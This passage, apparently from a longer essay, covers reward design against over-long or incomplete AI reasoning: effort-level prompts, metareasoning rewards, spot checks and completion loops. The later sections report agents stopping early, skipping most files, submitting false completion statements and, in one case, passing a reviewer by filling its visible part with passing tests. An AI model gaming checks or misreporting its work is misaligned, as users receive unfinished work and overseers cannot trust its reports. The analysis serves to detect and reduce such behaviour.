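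These are small models solving math problems with checkable answers. *LEASH* also mentions coding and instruction following in its summary, but outside math it reports results on only two sets of multiple-choice questions, and it leaves larger models and tool use for later work. All of these methods depend on a definition of "correct", which is much harder to give for an agent's job.

### Letting the user set the trade-off

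Since no single penalty suits every job, Kleinman and colleagues train the model to follow an effort level set in the prompt. They add a sentence such as "Let's spend 50% effort" to each training problem, with the percentage drawn from 20 to 100. A correct answer earns its reward only if it is shorter than a limit, which is that percentage of 2.5 times the average length of correct answers to the same prompt. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 10,000 at full effort, 4,000 at 40% and 2,000 at 20%. Harder problems get higher limits, and an answer well below the limit earns no more than one just below it.

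The resulting models could match their starting models' accuracy on math with far fewer tokens, but larger models saved less. Token use fell by an average factor of 3.4 at 1.5 billion weights, 3.0 at 7 billion, 2.1 at 14 billion and 2.0 at 32 billion. On MATH500, however, the largest model stayed three points below its starting accuracy even at full effort. Larger models may have less waste to remove, so the savings from small models may not carry over to commercial ones.

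The setting also worked on questions outside math, where higher effort generally meant longer reasoning and better results. Accuracy was higher than the starting model's on law-school admission questions, but lower on graduate-level science questions and a general knowledge test. A user who asks for full effort may therefore still get worse answers than the starting model would have given.

In another version, the prompt promised between one and five points for a correct answer, and the length limit rose with the points. The model learned to reason longer when the prompt promised more points. Promising fifty cents had made no detectable difference to the models that Belotti and colleagues tested, but here training had tied the length limit to the promise. A per-token penalty divided by the promised points worked less well. A small penalty gave no control over length, and a penalty ten times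 larger gave some control but kept answers under 2,000 tokens on every test.

This kind of training gives a model less incentive to be brief regardless of instructions, because the amount of reasoning it rewards depends on the prompt. But someone still has to choose the setting, and Sun and colleagues found that models did no better than chance at choosing it from a task description.

### The value of thinking a little longer

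Ideally, the model itself would judge whether more work is worthwhile. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a theory of such judgments, called rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes the theory's aim as choosing computations to maximize the reward of the resulting decisions minus the cost of the computations. Under this theory, a model should stop and act when no further computation is expected to improve the decision by more than the computation's cost.

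Suppose the agent can spend $0.20 on tests that raise the chance of a correct program from 90% to 93%. If a correct program is worth $50, testing is worth 0.03 × $50 − $0.20, or $1.30, so the agent should test. If the program is worth $5, testing loses $0.05. Under this rule, a check can be justified even if it usually finds nothing, because its value includes what it might find.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned this into a training reward. The reward for a chain of thought is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for its length. They sampled four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, trained the model on them, and repeated this five times. They compared this method with STaR, which trains on any chain that reaches the correct answer.

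| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama 3B | Metareasoning reward | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama 8B | Metareasoning reward | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The tests covered science, common sense, grade-school math and logic. A question counted as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model learned to save proportionally more tokens on easy questions, in line with the theory. The larger one used 36% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones under both methods, so it had learned to reason less in general but not to choose better when to reason. On a broader test not used in training, the larger model's accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.4%, although the researchers describe its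 performance as similar.

The researchers haven't tested the reward on agents, where they say it would need to account for the resources that tools use. The reward also requires a known correct answer, so a developer can't use it to check whether a long job is complete.

### Work that nobody checks

None of these penalties can protect a part of the job that doesn't affect the score. Where a developer can't check completeness, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies reducing or dropping the length penalty, because it competes with completeness. The alternative is to check more of the work for completeness.

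When a grader tests each requirement separately, the way it combines the results affects whether training favors skipping the long ones. Suppose a job has ten requirements worth 0.1 each, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. Suppose also that nine requirements take 2,000 tokens each and the last takes 15,000. The last one earns 0.1 but adds a penalty of 0.15, so training favors leaving it out. That may be reasonable if the user values each part separately, but not if a program with one part missing is useless. Giving a reward of 1 only for a complete job removes the incentive to skip the last requirement, but a model that never completes all ten learns nothing from that reward. A compromise is to give half the reward for the separate parts and half for completing everything. The last requirement then earns 0.55, well above its 0.15 penalty.

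Spot checks take less work when a job has many similar parts. Suppose an agent must fix 80 files, each takes 3,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.000001 per token. Skipping a file avoids a penalty of 0.003. If the grader inspects one file at random and withholds the whole reward of 1 when the agent has skipped it, each skipped file lowers the expected reward by 1/80, or 0.0125. One inspection per job is therefore enough to make skipping lower the agent's expected reward overall, as long as the agent can't predict which file the grader will choose and the inspection reliably detects skipping. A file that needed no changes looks the same whether or not the agent read it, so the developer may have to plant errors to detect skipping.

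After release, a spot check can reveal neglect but no longer changes what the model has learned. In the case Russell described, the agent had opened only 11 of 80 files, so checking two files at random would have exposed the neglect 98% of the time. If an agent skipped only four of the 80, checking ten at random would expose it 42% of the time.

An outer loop goes further by sending the agent back to whatever it left unfinished. Fu reports from practice that a "crude forced loop" or better training examples can greatly improve agents that stop early. The cause remains unclear, according to Fu, and the problem tends to get worse in larger, more capable models. Fu also cites an account that agents tend to declare a job done at the first sign of progress, such as one passing test. A loop can override that decision if it keeps its own list of requirements and marks them complete based on evidence,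 such as a changed file or a test result.

The loop depends on the quality of that evidence. Greenblatt's version accepted a written statement from the agent, which was sometimes false, and Opus 4.8 once got past a reviewer by filling the part the reviewer could read with passing tests. Results are better with a reliable outside check. When Sun and colleagues retried failed Terminal-Bench tasks at the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than when it always used that setting.

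Developers could also run the loop during training and count the tokens from every pass. Stopping early would then save no tokens, because the agent would have to return and finish the work. If the loop exists only in the released product, it can get unfinished jobs completed but doesn't change the model's tendency to stop early.

Each pass also uses compute. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the remaining items each time and has to reread a 50,000-token record before it continues. On a job with 80 items, the first pass completes 48, the second about 19, the third 8 and the fourth 3, while the amount of rereading stays the same. A faulty check can also reject finished work indefinitely. The loop therefore needs a limit on passes, and when it reaches that limit it should list the unfinished items for the user.
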